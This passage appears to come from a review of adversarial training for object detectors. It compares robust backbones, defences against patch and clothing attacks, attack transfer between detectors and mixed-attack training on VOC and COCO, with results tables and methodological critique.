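Each weight update therefore needs one backward pass, compared with 11 in ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step attack. If each batch is repeated eight times and the number of epochs is cut to an eighth, the total computation is close to that of training on clean images.

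The drawback is that the weights change immediately after each perturbation step, so the attack is always slightly out of date. This seems to matter little here, since ten-step training from a robust backbone gave 32.4 under the classification attack, compared with 32.2 for the method that needs less compute.

### Results on VOC

All the detectors below were adversarially trained at ε = 8. Those with ordinary starting weights began from a detector trained on clean VOC images.

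| Detector and training attack | Starting weights | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Gap | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, CWAT | Ordinary | 54.2 | 21.0 | 33.2 | 39% |
| SSD, CWAT | Robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 48% |
| Faster R-CNN, summed loss | Ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 39.5 | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN, summed loss | Robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 37.5 | 46% |
| Faster R-CNN, CWAT | Robust backbone | 69.0 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 47% |

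The two most accurate detectors still lose more than 35 points under attack. SSD loses less (29.7 points), but it scores lower on both clean and attacked images.

For Faster R-CNN, the robust backbone raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so the gap between them narrowed by only 2.0 points. That figure greatly understates the improvement. The undefended detector scores 80.4 on clean images. The detector trained from ordinary starting weights scores 21.9 points lower than that before any attack and loses another 39.5 under attack, a total shortfall of 61.4 points. With the robust backbone, the detector scores 10.7 points lower before any attack and loses another 37.5 under attack, a total of 48.2.

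The improvement also makes the defence worth using when a smaller share of images is attacked. By the rough averaging used for the other defences, an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with ordinary starting weights beats the undefended one if more than 54% of images are attacked. With a robust backbone, the threshold falls to 25%.

Li and colleagues also varied other training choices, and none mattered as much as the backbone. The last two rows of the table differ only in the training attack, and their robust scores are equal. Changing the optimiser moved the clean score by only about 4 points. Starting from a backbone trained only to classify clean images left the clean score at least 21 points below the 69.7 reached from a robust backbone.

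This is the best argument for improving training rather than adding modules. Dong and colleagues had attributed the accuracy lost in adversarial training to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones with the same weights. The detectors in the table also use all the same weights for both, yet starting from a robust backbone recovered about half of the accuracy Faster R-CNN had lost on clean images. The conflict may still explain some of the remaining 10.7-point loss.

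The two approaches are compatible. RobustDet's stored kernels could start from robust weights, which might make the discriminator's mistakes less damaging. LipSSD would be harder to combine with the recipe because its layers cannot load ordinary weights. Someone would first have to train a backbone with such layers on adversarial ImageNet images.

### Backbone against head

On COCO, Li and colleagues used a budget of 4 and tested three detectors with very different heads: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR. DN-DETR is a transformer detector, which compares all parts of the image with one another and outputs a set of objects directly, without default boxes. This design alone does not protect it, since an attack reduced its mAP@50 from 61.9 to 0.2 without adversarial training.

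After training with the recipe, the choice of backbone, the part of the detector that comes from image classification, affected robustness substantially, while the choice of head had little effect. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, raised Faster R-CNN's robust mAP@50 from 25.5 to 32.4. Each backbone needs its own adversarial training on ImageNet, so the 6.9-point gain may come partly from better starting weights and partly from better layers.

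Two other studies also suggest that the backbone matters, though neither tests adversarial training from a robust backbone. *Robust Onion* (2026) found that the backbone mattered far more than auxiliary modules in detectors that find objects described in free text, but it tested blur and other image degradation, not attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) attacked a large range of detectors with 20-step PGD and a closely related attack. Neither high clean accuracy nor size reliably indicated robustness, and detectors with transformer backbones did only marginally better than those with convolutional ones. A modern backbone therefore seems to help mainly when combined with adversarial training.

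A robust backbone may not need adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) takes its features from a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The method keeps the generator's weights fixed and trains only small connecting layers and the detection head. In image classification, it was more robust than the adversarially trained backbones it was compared with. But it adds noise to each image first, so a fair test needs an attack that averages over many draws of the noise, as with AdROD's random weights.

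### Patches and clothing

The recipe trains detectors against faint changes to the whole image, which do not resemble a printed patch or patterned clothes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, extended it to both. They kept the robust backbone and free training but changed the adversarial images:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, at a random place inside its box.
2. Cut the patch into 64 squares and keep the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
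3. Let pixel values in those squares change by up to 64, and add a perturbation of up to 4 to the whole image.

The random placement stops the detector from using the patch to locate the box. The faint whole-image perturbation was essential. With patches alone, the detector scored 1.6 against AdvTexture, an attack that covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern. Adding the perturbation raised the score to 24.9.

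The results below are Faster R-CNN's average precision for people at an overlap threshold of 0.5. AdvCaT is a second clothing attack that uses patterns resembling camouflage. The clean and patch scores come from real photographs, and the clothing scores come from images of computer-generated people.

| Training | Clean | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
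| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Robust-backbone recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The original recipe scored 30.5 against AdvTexture although it included no training on clothing patterns, while ten defences without training against whole-image perturbations scored at most 6.0. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues showed with simulated clothes that this protection is unreliable. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that the recipe could harm other detectors. FCOS scored 29.9 under the patch attack after the recipe and 53.9 without it, and DN-DETR scored 0.1 or less against both kinds of clothing.

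PBCAT improved on the recipe under every attack reported for all three detectors. Its weakest result was 16.8, for DN-DETR against AdvTexture. The choice of head therefore seems to matter more against clothing attacks than against whole-image attacks.

### How well attacks transfer between detectors

Li and colleagues attacked each detector through its own gradients. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues examined attacks made using a different detector from the one under attack. They tested COCO-trained detectors on VOC and measured AP_loc and CSR as well as mAP. AP_loc scores the boxes regardless of their labels, and CSR measures how often objects get the right label.

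The two measures show differences between attacks that mAP alone would hide. On YOLOv3, EBAD, an attack designed to change labels, lowered AP_loc by 20% and CSR by 51%. OSFD, which distorts the backbone's features without aiming at a particular error, lowered AP_loc by 94% and CSR by 70%. The distinction matters in practice because under an attack that mainly changes labels, a car can still detect that something is in its way.

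To study transfer, Winter and colleagues made OSFD images against one detector and showed them to others. They did the same with CAA, which attacks YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together and uses the objects' surroundings to make false labels plausible. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost:

| Detector under attack | Backbone | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | CAA |
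|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 95.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 54.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 15.8 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 10.6 |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 3.8 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors. The table supports this for DINO but gives little support for transformers in general. OSFD removed about 90% of the accuracy of DETR, a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone. It was also effective against Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone. Under CAA, the purely convolutional YOLOX was more robust than Mask R-CNN. DINO also has the largest backbone and the highest clean score of the five detectors, so its resistance could have several causes.

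The attack that harmed DINO most came from Mask R-CNN, the only source model with a similar backbone. This suggests that attacks work best when they are made on a model whose backbone is like the target's, and that part of DINO's apparent robustness comes from the lack of suitable attacks.

A defender also cannot infer much about worst-case accuracy from poor transfer. Untargeted TOG reduced the YOLOv3 it was made against to 1.9 mAP, while a second YOLOv3, from another software library, kept 59.5. The second network has the same design and is not meaningfully more robust; it scored higher because the attack was made with the first network's weights. Transformer detectors also collapse when the attacker has their weights. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) causes this collapse by attacking the step that selects which parts of the image to compare, and its perturbations also transfer between DETR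 and a version of DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues then used the attacks for adversarial training. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked VOC images, using one attack or a mixture. The best results came from combining OSFD with EBAD at a budget of 50, a level at which the changes are plainly visible. For YOLOv3, mAP was:

| Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD, budget 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges | Lowest |
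|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 | 8.3 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 53.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 64.8 |

PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image to make the detector report false objects. Against OSFD and EBAD, the detector trained on the mixture of attacks did slightly worse than detectors trained on each attack alone. But its lowest score across these attacks was 11.3 points higher than that of the best single-attack detector, while its clean accuracy was half a point lower. On Faster R-CNN, training on the same mixture raised the lowest score from 51.5 to 62.1.

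Replacing some of the attacked training images with clean ones gained little clean accuracy relative to the robustness lost. With CAA, cutting the attacked share from 100% to 25% raised the clean score by 2.0 points and lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. More clean images did not always raise the clean score. With OSFD, the detector's clean score was 73.5 after training only on attacked images and 71.8 when half of them were clean, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

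The mixed-attack YOLOv3's lowest score under attack is only 8.2 points below its clean score, compared with 37.5 points for Li and colleagues' best Faster R-CNN. The two figures measure different things, because Winter and colleagues appear to have made their test images by attacking the original detectors and reused them after fine-tuning, so the attacks were not tailored to the fine-tuned weights.

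Some of the scores would be very strange if the attacks had been made for the detectors' current weights. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD was more accurate under a milder version of CAA (73.9) than on clean images (73.5). Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under EBAD at a budget of 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues explain this by the move from COCO to VOC, which brought the training images closer to the test images. But any change to the weights would weaken an attack made for the old ones.

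The shortcut is understandable because the attacks are slow. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, so attacking VOC's roughly 5,000 training images in each of 50 rounds of training would take one graphics card more than four months. Testing takes less time, since each fine-tuned detector needs only one new set of attacked images. Until someone runs that test, the advantage of mixed training has been shown only against attackers who have the original detector, and is promising but untested against those who have the defended one.
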